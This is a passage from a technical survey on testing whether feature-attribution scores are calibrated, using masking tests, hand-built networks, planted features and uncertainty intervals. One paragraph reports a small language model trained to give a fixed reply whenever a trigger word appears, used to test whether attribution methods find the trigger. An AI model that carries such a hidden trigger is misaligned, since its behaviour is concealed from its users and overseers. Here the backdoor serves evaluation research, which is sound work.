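4. **Sample features across the whole range of scores.** In most images nearly all areas score close to zero, and a purely random sample would contain few high scores.
5. **Mask each sampled feature and record the effect.**
6. **Group the features by score and plot the average effect in each group against the average score.**
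7. **Fit a line to the individual features.** Report the slope, intercept and mean absolute error beside the rank correlation, which should be computed within each input and then averaged.

Features from the same image are not independent, so the margins of error should come from resampling whole images. The sampling in step 4 also changes the mix of features, so estimating the mean absolute error for a typical feature requires weighting the sample back to the original proportions.

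Suppose the plot looks like this, with invented figures:

| Average score | Average drop |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.35 | 0.16 |

The order is perfect, and a line through these averages has a slope of 0.34 and an intercept of 0.04. A score of 0.30 is three times a score of 0.10, but the corresponding drops on the line are about 0.14 and 0.08, a ratio of 1.9. These scores therefore support claims about order but not about ratios or amounts. With the same slope and an intercept near zero, they would have supported ratios on average, as long as the points followed the line.

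The plot is necessary because a good slope can hide a systematic error. Take a second input to the toy model in which a and b are present and c is absent. The output is 0.5, and the Shapley values and single-masking drops are both (0.40, 0, 0). Pooling these three points with the three from the full input gives a slope of 0.94 and an intercept of 0.06, which looks almost calibrated, but the plot would show that features with a score of 0.15 have an average drop of 0.30. The second input also shows that a line fitted to one input may not fit another. The formula 0.24 + 0.4 · score was exact for the full input, but here it would predict a drop of 0.24 for b and c, whose actual drops are 0.

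A slope below 1 can mean that a method exaggerates differences, but random error in the scores, such as the sampling error in LIME, also flattens the line. Recomputing the scores with more samples helps to tell these causes apart, because the slope will rise towards its true value if sampling error was flattening it.

### Masked inputs and the training data

Every test that masks features without retraining the model is open to the objection that masked inputs are unlike the training data. The output may drop because the model was not trained on images with black squares, rather than because of what the squares cover.

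Gomez and colleagues looked for this directly. They took 100 bird photographs at various stages of the deletion and insertion tests and used a two-dimensional projection to compare the network's internal representations of them with those of 500 unaltered photographs. With 40 percent of the image masked, the representations were already far from those of the unaltered photographs. The representations of blurred images were also farther away, but apparently less so. Deletion Correlation and Insertion Correlation use the same altered images, so the objection applies to them too.

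The objection matters when someone interprets the drop as the amount of evidence in the masked area, and it affects tests of size more than tests of order. Suppose the edges of a black square lower the output by 0.05 wherever the square is placed. The order of the drops and their correlation with the scores stay the same, but the intercept rises by 0.05 and the ratios between drops shrink, so true effects of 0.20 and 0.10 appear as 0.25 and 0.15. A positive intercept may therefore come from the masking rather than the attribution method. One can check this by masking areas that are very unlikely to matter, such as plain sky, and seeing whether the output still drops.

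Retraining on masked inputs avoids the problem, but the retrained model may use different features from the original, so its accuracy is weak evidence of the size of an effect in the original model. Cai and colleagues suggest retraining only the final classification layer on the masked data and keeping the rest of the network fixed. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. Another approach leaves the network unchanged and corrects its probabilities on masked inputs.

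The easiest precaution is to run the procedure twice with different replacements, such as blurred patches and patches of average colour. If the slope is 0.9 with one and 0.4 with the other, researchers have to state which replacement they used whenever they report the size of an effect.

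## Testing scores on models whose workings are known

A mismatch in a masking test may come from how the model responds to masked inputs rather than from the scores. Researchers can rule this out if they know how the model computes its output. For example, if f = 3x₁ + 2x₂, with both features at 1 and a baseline of 0, the contributions are 3 and 2. Scores of 6 and 4 would have the right ratio but be twice as large as they should be.

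Researchers who test attribution scores on a model whose workings are known still have to choose which effect the scores should match. For example, *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) constructs its true explanations from a definition of importance based on interventions on the input.

### Networks with weights set by hand

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks that each do one simple thing, such as adding up weighted features or letting one feature cancel another. They derived the correct scores by setting inputs to a baseline value, usually 0, and measured the mean squared error of each method's scores. This tests the size of the scores, because doubling correct scores or adding a constant to them would produce an error.

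Nearly every method had an error of zero on the networks that only add up weighted features. Gradient × input always gives a feature with the value 0 a score of 0, so its error was 11.9 on networks where that value is informative, as a heart rate of 0 would be. The other methods had errors of zero or almost zero on those networks.

Mean squared error, like infidelity, doesn't show what kind of error the scores contain. A fitted slope and intercept would, but they are not among the benchmark's default measures.

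Testing on models whose workings are known can also expose software faults that researchers might mistake for discoveries about an ordinary trained network. One of the networks includes features that add the same amount to every class and so can't affect the predicted probabilities. When Lee and colleagues ran DeepLIFT, a relative of integrated gradients, with the default settings of the popular software library Captum, it gave these features large scores. The error disappeared when they computed scores for the outputs before the softmax and applied a normalisation step from the original DeepLIFT paper.

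Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, set the weights of 14 graph neural networks by hand. Each network detects one motif, a particular arrangement of atoms in a molecule. Early layers recognise small pieces, such as a carbon with two hydrogens bonded to another carbon, and later layers combine them. Every network classified its validation set without error, including more than five million molecules that lack the motif.

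The correct explanation is the set of atoms that make up the motif. Matuszek and colleagues compared the scores with this set using AUROC, a ranking measure, and state that a perfect AUROC "does not quantify calibration of attribution scores or margins between them". A perfect AUROC guarantees that some threshold separates the motif from the other atoms, but someone explaining a trained network wouldn't know where to set it.

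The same networks could test whether scores are the right size. One motif is a carbon with one hydrogen, double-bonded to an oxygen and single-bonded to a third atom. In a molecule with one such group, masking any of the three atoms lowers the output from 1 to 0. Each atom should therefore score 1 if scores are meant to match the effect of masking that atom alone, or one third if they are meant to be Shapley values. The WOMBAT evaluation doesn't make this comparison.

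### How integrated gradients failed on WOMBAT

Integrated gradients had the best results in WOMBAT. With a version of the networks whose output can't exceed 1, it ranked the atoms perfectly in every tested molecule for 11 of the 14 motifs. For the other three, it failed on 39 of 7,660 molecules, 173 of 1,137 (about 15 percent) and 2 of 31.

In one failure, a carbon outside the motif scored higher than some atoms inside it. This carbon is attached to a nitrogen that has four carbon neighbours. Removing the carbon leaves the prediction at 1, so its masking effect is zero. But on the line that integrated gradients follows from the baseline, every input is scaled by a factor t between 0 and 1. One unit in the network detects nitrogens with at least four carbon neighbours, and on this line its value is

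ReLU(4t³ − 3)

where ReLU sets negative values to 0. The cube arises because each of the four signals multiplies three scaled quantities, for the carbon, the nitrogen and the bond. On the real molecule, t is 1 and the unit's value is 1. At t = 0.97, its value is about 0.65, and slightly increasing the extra carbon's input raises both the unit's value and the network's output. These slopes give the carbon a positive score, although no real molecule is 97 percent present.

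Matuszek and colleagues used this insight to build a second network for the three-atom motif, adding layers that pass redundant signals between neighbouring atoms. On real molecules, the new network follows the same rule as the original. Integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 molecules with the original network, but in only 7.6 percent of them with the new one. The mean AUROC was still 0.97, which obscured the mistakes in the other 92.4 percent.

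The two networks' outputs agree on real molecules but differ on the scaled ones in between. With a planted answer, the tester doesn't need to rely on the model's response to unnatural inputs, but the attribution method may still depend on that response.

### Synthetic data with computable Shapley values

Another approach is to train a network in the usual way on artificial data. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale et al., 2021) presents XAI-Bench, which generates features from distributions with known formulas. Researchers can therefore sample replacement values from the exact conditional distributions and use them to compute the network's conditional Shapley values. With real data, they would have to estimate a very large number of distributions to do this.

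XAI-Bench reports the correlation between these Shapley values and a method's scores. For a network trained on features with pairwise correlations of 0.5, the scores' correlation with the Shapley values was 0.93 for SHAPR (a version of SHAP that allows for dependent features), 0.81 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME. This measure doesn't test whether the scores have the right scale. The benchmark could test that by fitting a line to the scores and the true values, since it has the true values in the units of the output.

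XAI-Bench also computes infidelity. L2X's scores had a correlation of −0.01 with the Shapley values, but its infidelity was lower than SHAPR's, at 0.025 against 0.036. XAI-Bench measures infidelity by adding random noise to the features, so a method can do well on it without approximating Shapley values.

*AGOP-IxG* (2026) tests shares of the total score. In its linear dataset, five of the 20 features determine the label, and the correct score for feature j is

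|wⱼ(xⱼ − mean of xⱼ)| / sum of the same quantity over the five features

The weights wⱼ belong to the formula that generated the labels, while the scores describe a network trained on those labels. If the network learned a slightly different rule, a score that describes the network accurately will count as wrong. Lee and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for this reason, so they pair their synthetic data with hand-built networks.

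### Data that force a model to use a feature

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, altered real data so that a network had to rely on a planted feature. They took photographs of two similar bird species and replaced the labels with random ones, so the birds were useless for prediction. They then altered every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. Any network that is right far more than half the time on new images must be using the alteration.

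Their measure is the share of the total absolute score that falls in the region where an alteration could occur:

share = Σ |scores in the region| / Σ |all scores|

The watermark region also matters in unaltered images, because the absence of a watermark is evidence for the other label. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95 percent accuracy, and for these, close to 100 percent of the attribution should fall in the region. SHAP did best of five methods, placing an average of 69 percent there when the region covered 40 percent of the image. A random heatmap would have placed 40 percent there. The test can't confirm that the amounts are correct, and it ignores how the score is divided within the region.

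Zhou and colleagues also made the birds partly informative by keeping each original label with probability r, where r is at least 0.5. From Shapley values of accuracy, they derive that the region's share should be at least 1.5 − r for a network with perfect accuracy, or at least 70 percent when r is 0.8. The share SHAP gave to watermarks fell as r rose, as expected, but even SHAP showed no such trend for other alterations. This test is looser because the bound concerns accuracy over a dataset, whereas a heatmap explains one output.

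For text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The classifier was over 97 percent accurate, so it must have used these words, but they made up 7.9 percent of the text and received only 8.6 percent of its attention weight.

The random labels are essential. An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), planted objects whose relative importance was supposed to be known in advance. Zhou and colleagues object that a network could ignore a planted object if the background already predicts the label perfectly. They also trained a network on another such dataset, of dogs and birds with matching backgrounds. It could classify accurately from either the animal or the background alone, so the supposedly correct answer,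 that only the background mattered, was wrong.

Planted words can also test attribution scores for language models. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol that inserts known shortcut words and checks whether they rank near the top, which tests the order of the scores. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contained a trigger word, then measured the trigger's share of the attribution. In the version that responded most reliably, this share was 100 percent for masking one word at a time, 67 percent for sampled Shapley values and 4 percent for integrated gradients. In a less reliable version, no method gave the trigger more than 8 percent, but the correct share may also have been lower, since other words could have had more influence on the reply.

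### Language models that state their own weights

A language model can also report in words how much each factor counted in its decisions. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested such reports in *Self-Interpretability*, using GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each five random weights between −100 and 100 for attributes like ceiling height. They trained the models on 5,000 example choices that followed these weights but never showed them the weights.

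A regression on new choices recovered the weights each model was actually using. Plunkett and colleagues then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighted each attribute.

| Correlation of stated weights with weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
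| After further training on examples of accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The correlations in the first row are near zero, so the answers couldn't be guessed from common sense. Training on accurate reports also improved the models' reports of preferences they already had, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

Plunkett and colleagues standardised both sets of weights before comparing them, so these results concern the pattern of the weights and not their scale. Suppose a model's actual weights are 80, 40 and −20, and its stated weights are 60, 40 and 10. The correlation is 1, although the ratios are wrong and the last weight has the wrong sign. The natural test would compare ratios, since multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes which option ranks first.

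Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open Qwen3 models. They rescaled the weights recovered from choices so that the largest had an absolute value of 100. This would have let them compare sizes, but they again reported a correlation. For the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.83 between two stages of training on choices alone. The model already chose well at the earlier stage, so good decisions don't guarantee accurate reports. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation ended up negative, which Atkinson and colleagues can't explain.

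An accurate report may not come from the process that makes the decision. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that the model could be retrieving a fact about its preferences that was stored during training. Atkinson and colleagues found some evidence of a shared process by estimating how much each part of the added weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two sets of estimates had an average similarity of 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others (1 would mean the same pattern). The groups overlapped, so a low similarity in a single model is only weak evidence that its reports are inaccurate.

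### Whether the results carry over to trained models

The main objection to planted tests is that hand-built networks may be unlike trained ones. Lee and colleagues ran the same tests on both kinds, with these mean squared errors:

| Method | Cancelling features, hand-built | Cancelling features, trained | Interacting features, hand-built | Interacting features, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.084 |
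| Sampled Shapley values | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0.099 | 0.104 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |

Integrated gradients was much worse than sampled Shapley values on the hand-built networks with cancelling features, but about as good on the trained networks. Lee and colleagues suggest that cancellation in the hand-built networks pushes the gradients to zero, whereas trained networks spread the same behaviour over many neurons. Some of the error on the trained networks also arises because they only approximate the intended rule.

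Results can also differ between hand-built designs. Matuszek and colleagues built another network, using a more conventional type of layer, to detect molecules containing both fluorine and a carbon–oxygen double bond. Integrated gradients had a mean AUROC of only 0.71 and produced no perfect ranking in 9,999 molecules. One reason is that this network represents oxygen as a row of zeros, the same as the baseline, so the oxygen gets no credit even though the bond requires it.

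Defenders of planted tests mostly accept these limits. Matuszek and colleagues make no claim about how often the failures they report occur in trained networks, and they warn against using WOMBAT to rank methods. *AttributionLab* (2023) compares its synthetic networks to a laboratory, where researchers can examine a method thoroughly before deployment. Liu and colleagues imitate real datasets by copying the correlations between features, but concede that their imitations almost certainly still differ from the real data.

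These replies justify using planted tests to look for faults. A single failure on a simple network refutes the claim that a method never credits irrelevant features, but a pass is weak evidence of how the method behaves on a larger network. The size of the scores is especially unlikely to carry over, because the slope between scores and effects can change between inputs even within the toy model. Using a slope measured on a planted network to correct a different network's scores would therefore be a mistake.

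Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before explaining the real model. Developers train models that are guaranteed to use a known feature and check whether the attribution method finds it. The result is more relevant to the real model if these models share its architecture and are trained on similar data, though the known feature may still be simpler than what the real model has learned.

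## Checking the error bars around scores

LIME and most approximations of Shapley values mask random subsets of the features, so running them twice on the same input can give different scores. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured how much the score for a person's age changed when only the random seed changed. The score's share of the total attribution changed by a median of 0.09 percentage points for Kernel SHAP and 0.44 for LIME. Some methods now put an interval around each score to show this kind of uncertainty. Checking an interval requires knowing which value it should contain.

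### Three sources of uncertainty

The toy model f = 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.3bc shows three reasons why a score may be uncertain.

The first source of error is too few samples. Suppose we estimate the Shapley value of feature b by adding the features in random orders and averaging b's contributions. Each order gives either 0.3 or 0, with equal probability, so the average of n orders has a standard error of 0.15/√n. With 100 orders, a 95 percent interval extends about 0.03 on either side of the estimate. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many orders.

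The second is the misfit of a linear explanation. If all samples have equal weight, the linear model closest to the toy model is 0.025 + 0.40a + 0.15b + 0.15c. It is either 0.075 too high or 0.075 too low for every combination of features, and more samples can't reduce this error.

The third is the choice of method or baseline. In the earlier examples, the score for b varied with it from 0 to 0.30. An interval computed within one method doesn't account for this choice.

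*φ-Table* (2025) adds the fitted model to the list of sources of uncertainty, because training on different data would change the scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) makes the same point about Shapley values for whole types of input, such as text or images. The methods below all treat the trained model as fixed.

| Method | What it provides | Too few samples | Linear misfit | Choice of method or baseline |
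|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesLIME and BayesSHAP | An interval around each LIME or SHAP score | Covered | Reported separately | Not covered |
| Conformal regression | An interval around a fast model's guess at each score | Covers the fast model's error instead | Not covered | Not covered |
| Conformal explainers | A set of features meant to preserve the prediction | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
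| Calibrated Explanations | An interval around a change in a corrected probability | No random sampling | No linear fit | Not covered |
| Ranking tests | The top ranks that should survive more sampling | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, turned the linear fits behind LIME and Kernel SHAP into Bayesian regressions. They call the results BayesLIME and BayesSHAP. Both assume that the network's output for a masked input z is

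f(z) = φ · z + ε, with ε ~ Normal(0, σ² / π(z))

Here z is a list of ones and zeros that records which features are present, φ contains the scores, and ε is the error of the linear explanation. π(z) is the sample weight that LIME or Kernel SHAP would use. A large weight means the linear model should be accurate for that masked input.

A Bayesian regression starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantities before any data arrive, and updates it to a posterior. Slack and colleagues choose a weak prior, so the data mostly determine the result. If Z has one row for each masked input and Y contains the network's outputs, then

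V = (Zᵀ diag(π) Z + I)⁻¹

φ̂ = V Zᵀ diag(π) Y

The posterior for the scores is centred on φ̂, which equals the ordinary LIME or Kernel SHAP score if the weights are the same. The method therefore adds an interval without changing the explanation. With s² as the average weighted squared error of the fit, and enough samples, the 95 percent credible interval for feature i is approximately

φ̂ᵢ ± 1.96 · s · √Vᵢᵢ

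If the regression's assumptions hold, the score lies in this interval with 95 percent probability. For the toy model with equal weights, s is 0.075. With 100 random masks, Vᵢᵢ is about 4/100, so the interval for b is about 0.15 ± 0.03.

Slack and colleagues give an example with a model that predicts whether criminal defendants in the COMPAS dataset will be rearrested. With 100 masked samples, LIME seemed to identify a most important feature, but the BayesLIME intervals overlapped too much to rank the features. With 2,000 samples, the intervals were narrow enough to show that being female had the largest score.

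A narrow interval doesn't mean that the linear explanation is accurate, because a poor linear fit widens the interval only while samples are scarce. Slack and colleagues prove that as the number of samples grows, the interval shrinks to zero, while the estimated error of the linear model converges to its true value. In the toy model, the interval for b would narrow around 0.15, while the misfit would stay at 0.075.

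Slack and colleagues provide a second number for the misfit, the posterior density of ε at zero, which is higher when the linear model fits better. Because it is a density and not a probability, it can exceed 1, and for the toy model it would be about 5.3. To test it, they used it to select explanations of 15 handwritten digits, masked the top-scoring regions and had 31 people guess each digit. People were wrong 30.7 percent of the time, against 25.7 percent when ordinary LIME fidelity had selected the explanations. The higher error rate suggests that the density helps to find regions that matter, although the test used only the order of the scores and relied on human readers instead of the network.

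### Calculating how many more samples to draw

The width of the interval also indicates how much more computation a user needs. After S samples, the number of additional ones is

G = 4s² / (π̄ · (W / z)²) − S

where π̄ is the average sample weight and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. Slack and colleagues describe W as the width of the interval, but in their derivation it is the distance from the centre to one end. Someone who wants an interval 0.02 wide should therefore enter 0.01. For the toy model after 100 samples, this gives 864 − 100 = 764 more.

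The formula worked well on images of the digit 4. Slack and colleagues drew 200 samples for each image, calculated G for six target widths, and got intervals close to those widths. The required number of samples varied from 200 to 20,000 at the stricter targets, so a fixed default will be too large for some images and too small for others.

Choosing the samples carefully reduces the number of network runs needed. Slack and colleagues favour masked inputs for which the linear model's prediction is most uncertain. On photographs of French bulldogs, the estimated fit stabilised within a few hundred runs, compared with over 1,000 for random masking. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) proposes another selection method, EAGLE, and reports narrower 90 percent intervals than BayesLIME on two datasets about credit and income. Narrower intervals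 are an improvement only if they still contain the right value about 90 percent of the time.

### Testing the coverage of the intervals

Slack and colleagues checked coverage by computing 95 percent intervals from 100 masked samples and counting how often the intervals contained the "true" score. They obtained this score by running the same method with 10,000 samples.

| Data | BayesLIME coverage (%) | BayesSHAP coverage (%) |
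|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 95.5 | 87.9 |
| German Credit | 96.9 | 89.6 |
| Four classes of photographs | 91.4 to 94.8 | 89.2 to 94.6 |
| Seven handwritten digits | 95.2 to 97.2 | 90.1 to 98.4 |

Slack and colleagues consider both methods well calibrated. That is a fair description of BayesLIME, whose coverage ranged from 91.4 to 97.2 percent. Coverage for BayesSHAP varied more, from 87.9 to 98.4 percent, and on COMPAS its intervals missed 12.1 percent of the time, more than twice the intended rate. The COMPAS and German Credit models were random forests, and the image models were neural networks.

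BayesLIME's coverage also depends on the prior. A strong prior belief that the linear model fits almost perfectly reduced coverage to 72.2 percent on the digit 4, and a strong belief in a large error raised it to 100 percent by making the intervals too wide.

Because the true score comes from the same method, good coverage shows that the interval from 100 samples is a realistic estimate of where the score from 10,000 would fall. It doesn't show that the score matches a measured effect. In the toy model, more samples would narrow the interval for b around 0.15 without moving it closer to 0.30, the drop from masking b alone. Testing whether the interval predicts the effect of masking would require counting how often it contains the measured drop.

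### Conformal intervals for approximated scores

Conformal prediction builds an interval from past errors without assuming that they follow a normal distribution or any other particular one. Suppose a model has made predictions for 99 cases that it didn't see in training, and we sort the absolute errors from smallest to largest. If a new case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the old ones, so it has at least a 95 percent chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.04, the interval is the new prediction ± 0.04.

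The argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This holds when all the cases are drawn independently from one population, but not when new cases come from a changed population. The coverage is also an average over all cases. If a tenth of loan applicants are unusual, the intervals could be correct for only 59 percent of them and 99 percent of the rest, and coverage would still be 95 percent.

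In *Approximating Score-based Explanation Techniques Using Conformal Regression*, Alkhatib, Boström and colleagues (2023) trained fast models to approximate the scores from TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models made of decision trees, and put a 95 percent conformal interval around each approximated score. They also tried dividing the errors by an estimate of each case's difficulty, so that easier cases could have narrower intervals, but none of their own estimates significantly changed the average width.

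On 30 tabular datasets, the better imitator without difficulty estimates produced intervals with average widths between 1.2 and 19.3 percent of the range of each feature's TreeSHAP scores. The other imitator, a neural network, produced intervals averaging 25 times that range on data about customers leaving a company. Intervals that wide can have perfect coverage and still be useless. The average fell to 20 percent for the ten most important features, probably because the average over all features included some whose scores hardly varied.

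Even if each feature's score has a 95 percent interval, the explanation as a whole is less certain. With 20 features and independent errors, the chance that all 20 intervals are correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson (2024), in *Estimating Quality of Approximated Shapley Values Using Conformal Prediction*, therefore predict how similar an entire approximate explanation is to the true Shapley values, and put a conformal interval around that similarity. They tested this on 20 datasets. A user can reject an explanation with low predicted similarity, but can't tell from the prediction which scores are wrong.

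In both cases, the target is the output of a slower attribution method, so the guarantee does not cover the size of an effect. The conformal argument would also work with measured effects. For example, someone could choose one random region in each of 99 images, mask it, and record the difference between its score and the drop in output. If the 95th smallest difference is 0.12, then score ± 0.12 will contain the drop for a random region of a new image at least 95 percent of the time. This would test calibration, and a wide interval would show that the scores predict the drops poorly.

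### Conformal explainers

Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, use conformal prediction to choose which parts of an image to keep. Their method aims to preserve the predicted class at a rate the user selects, and doesn't require true attribution scores:

1. For each calibration image, find the highest threshold at which the features scoring at or above it still produce the original class when everything else takes its baseline value.
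2. Choose a common threshold that is no higher than the individual thresholds of about 95 percent of these images.
3. In a new image, keep every feature that scores at least the common threshold.

Their theorem states that the probability of excluding a feature needed to preserve the class is at most 5 percent, assuming only that the images are independent draws from the same distribution. However, the proof also relies on the unstated assumption that adding lower-scoring features never changes the prediction back to a wrong class.

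The conformal argument correctly limits how often the common threshold is too high for a new image, but it doesn't guarantee that every lower threshold works. Suppose an image has three regions that score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the network predicts "dog" from the first region alone, "cat" from the first two, and "dog" from all three. The image's individual threshold is 0.5, because the first region is enough for "dog". If the common threshold is 0.2, the image counts as a success because 0.2 is below 0.5. But the method then keeps the first two regions, and the network predicts "cat".

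The assumption holds for a linear model with two classes if the scores are the features' exact contributions to the output. Adding features from the highest score to the lowest then raises the output before lowering it towards its value for the full input, so the class can't change and change back. This isn't guaranteed for neural networks. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves a related result, that the probability of preserving the prediction, averaged over all inputs, never falls as one adds features if the omitted features take random values compatible with the kept ones. This doesn't rule out reversals in a single image with a fixed baseline, which is the case Alkhatib and Lowry study.

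The version that selects individual pixels missed the 95 percent target for preserving the class in 19 of 25 combinations of attribution method and dataset, drawn from five of the datasets. GradientSHAP, a gradient-based approximation of SHAP, preserved the class for only 78.7 percent of cat and dog photographs. With over 9,000 test images, chance can't explain a gap of that size. Reversals are a likely cause, although the experiments don't isolate their effect. Keeping whole patches of similar pixels worked better, and the lowest rate on the same five datasets was 90.5 percent.

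A small change to the first step would remove the extra assumption. The step could use the highest threshold for which it and every lower threshold preserve the class, rather than the highest threshold that preserves the class. In the example above, this would be 0.1. If the common threshold is no higher than this value, the kept features must preserve the prediction. However, the method will usually keep more of the image.

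The guarantee would still apply only to the set of kept features as a whole, so an individual feature in it may be irrelevant. Keeping the entire image also always preserves the class. On the cat and dog photographs, Kernel SHAP preserved every prediction but kept an average of 96 percent of the pixels. FastSHAP, a network trained to output approximate Shapley values, kept 19 percent and preserved 88.7 percent of the predictions. Like a ranking test, the guarantee gives no information about the size of the scores.

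### Calibrated Explanations

Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrated Explanations*, start by correcting the classifier's probabilities instead of its attribution scores. Their method, for models with two classes, uses a technique called Venn-Abers prediction:

1. Add the new case to the calibration data with the label 0, fit an isotonic regression from the model's outputs to the labels, and read off the new case's probability, p₀.
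2. Repeat this with the label 1 to get p₁.
3. Report the interval from p₀ to p₁, and combine them into a single probability, p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

For example, if p₀ is 0.60 and p₁ is 0.70, p is 0.64. A wide interval means one additional case can change the fitted probability considerably, usually because the calibration data contains few similar cases.

To score a feature, the method replaces its value with alternatives, obtains a corrected probability for each altered case, and subtracts their average from p:

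score = p − average p′

interval = from p − average p′₁ to p − average p′₀

Primed values belong to the altered cases. For categorical features, the alternatives are all the other possible values, and for numerical features, they are values from the calibration data on either side of a threshold. The score therefore measures the average change in the corrected probability when only that feature changes. Repeating the calculation with the same data gives the same result, so there is no sampling noise.

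The score's interval leaves out part of the uncertainty because it treats p, the original probability, as a single number. Suppose the altered cases have an average interval from 0.40 to 0.50, and the score's interval runs from 0.14 to 0.24. If p could also vary between 0.60 and 0.70, the score could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.30, which is twice as wide a range.

The Calibrated Explanations documentation page *Calibrated interval semantics* warns against presenting the feature intervals as formal coverage guarantees without a proof. The guarantees apply to the class probabilities, and only if new cases resemble the calibration data. Altered cases are less likely to resemble it, because they may combine values that never occur together. The feature interval is best read as an indication of how well the calibration data determine the probabilities involved.

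### How far down a ranking to trust

A reader who only needs the order of the scores still has to know whether more sampling would change it. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, the median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for Kernel SHAP and 0.944 for LIME. These figures cover the whole list and don't show whether the top few places would stay the same.

*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) tests a feature ranking one place at a time. It compares the top feature with every lower one, then does the same for the second feature, and stops at the first place it can't confirm. If the error rate α is 0.05, the probability that all the confirmed places are correct is at least 95 percent. These tests concern only the order of the features, while the p-values of SHAP-XRT concern whether a feature affects the output.

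The feature in first place may owe its position to a lucky sample, so an ordinary comparison would be too lenient. Goldwasser and Hooker allow for this by calculating how surprising its lead is, given that it came first. When the runner-up is the closest competitor, the test simplifies to

(φ̂₁ − φ̂₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂) > z

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of single samples, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of samples, and z is 1.96 for α = 0.05. With equal numbers of samples, each feature needs about

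n = (z / (φ̂₁ − φ̂₂))² · (s₁² + s₂²)

Establishing the order of two features with scores of 0.20 and 0.15, each with a standard deviation of 0.15, takes 70 samples per feature. If the gap were 0.01, it would take about 1,730. In the toy model, the gap between b and c is zero, so no number of samples can establish their order.

A user can't keep sampling until the test succeeds, because repeated testing raises the chance of a false result. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two algorithms that address this. One uses a stricter test that remains valid however often it is applied. The other discards the samples for two features after a failed comparison and draws new ones, which concentrates the sampling on features with close scores. For one person in a census dataset, marital status was so clearly ahead of the other features that it never needed more than the initial 100 samples.

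In tests on neural networks trained on five tabular datasets, with 50 runs for each of 30 inputs, the procedure's error rate never exceeded α. The most common ranking across runs served as the truth, so this is again a test of convergence. For more than a quarter of the German Credit inputs, the procedure couldn't confirm even the top feature at α = 0.05. Some positions in a list of the five main reasons for a credit decision may therefore depend on the random seed.

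Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure how much the scores of different features overlap across runs. For two features whose scores have distributions p and q, the separation is

d = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

The separation between two features is 0 if their score distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A ranking is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features for which every pair has a separation above a chosen limit, which was 0.9 in the experiments. For normal distributions with equal spread, a separation of 0.9 requires the average scores to be about 2.7 standard deviations apart. The measure suits someone who will see the result of a single run, since more runs improve the estimate of the overlap but don't reduce the overlap itself. Goldwasser and Hooker's test suits someone who averages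 many samples, because the average becomes more precise as samples are added.

Conti and colleagues ran each method 50 times on 50 inputs from each of four tabular datasets. With random forests, SHAP was at least as stable as LIME for 74 to 100 percent of the inputs, depending on the dataset. On two datasets SHAP barely varied between runs, so its features were perfectly separated. They point out that a method can be perfectly stable without being faithful to the model, for example by scoring the features 3, 2 and 1 in alphabetical order. Conversely, an accurate method will have low stability if the features are almost equally important.

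Identifying the top features can be easier than ranking them. On data about customers leaving a company, LIME's top four features were clearly separate from the rest for about 30 percent of inputs, and its top six were for about 60 percent. For many of those inputs, a report could name six important features without putting them in order.

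## Correcting the model's probabilities when inputs are masked

LIME, Kernel SHAP and single-feature masking all calculate their scores from the network's outputs on masked inputs. The intervals around those scores are calculated as if the outputs were correct. If a network's probabilities are wrong whenever part of an image is black, more sampling makes the scores converge to the wrong values. Some recent methods therefore correct the probabilities before the attribution method uses them, without changing the network.

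The toy model f = 0.1 + 0.4a + 0.3bc shows how such a correction changes the scores. Suppose f is the probability of "dog" and is correct for the full input, but the model is too confident whenever a feature is missing, and halving the log-odds would fix this. For masked inputs, an output of 0.1 then becomes 0.25, 0.4 becomes 0.45, and 0.5 stays the same.

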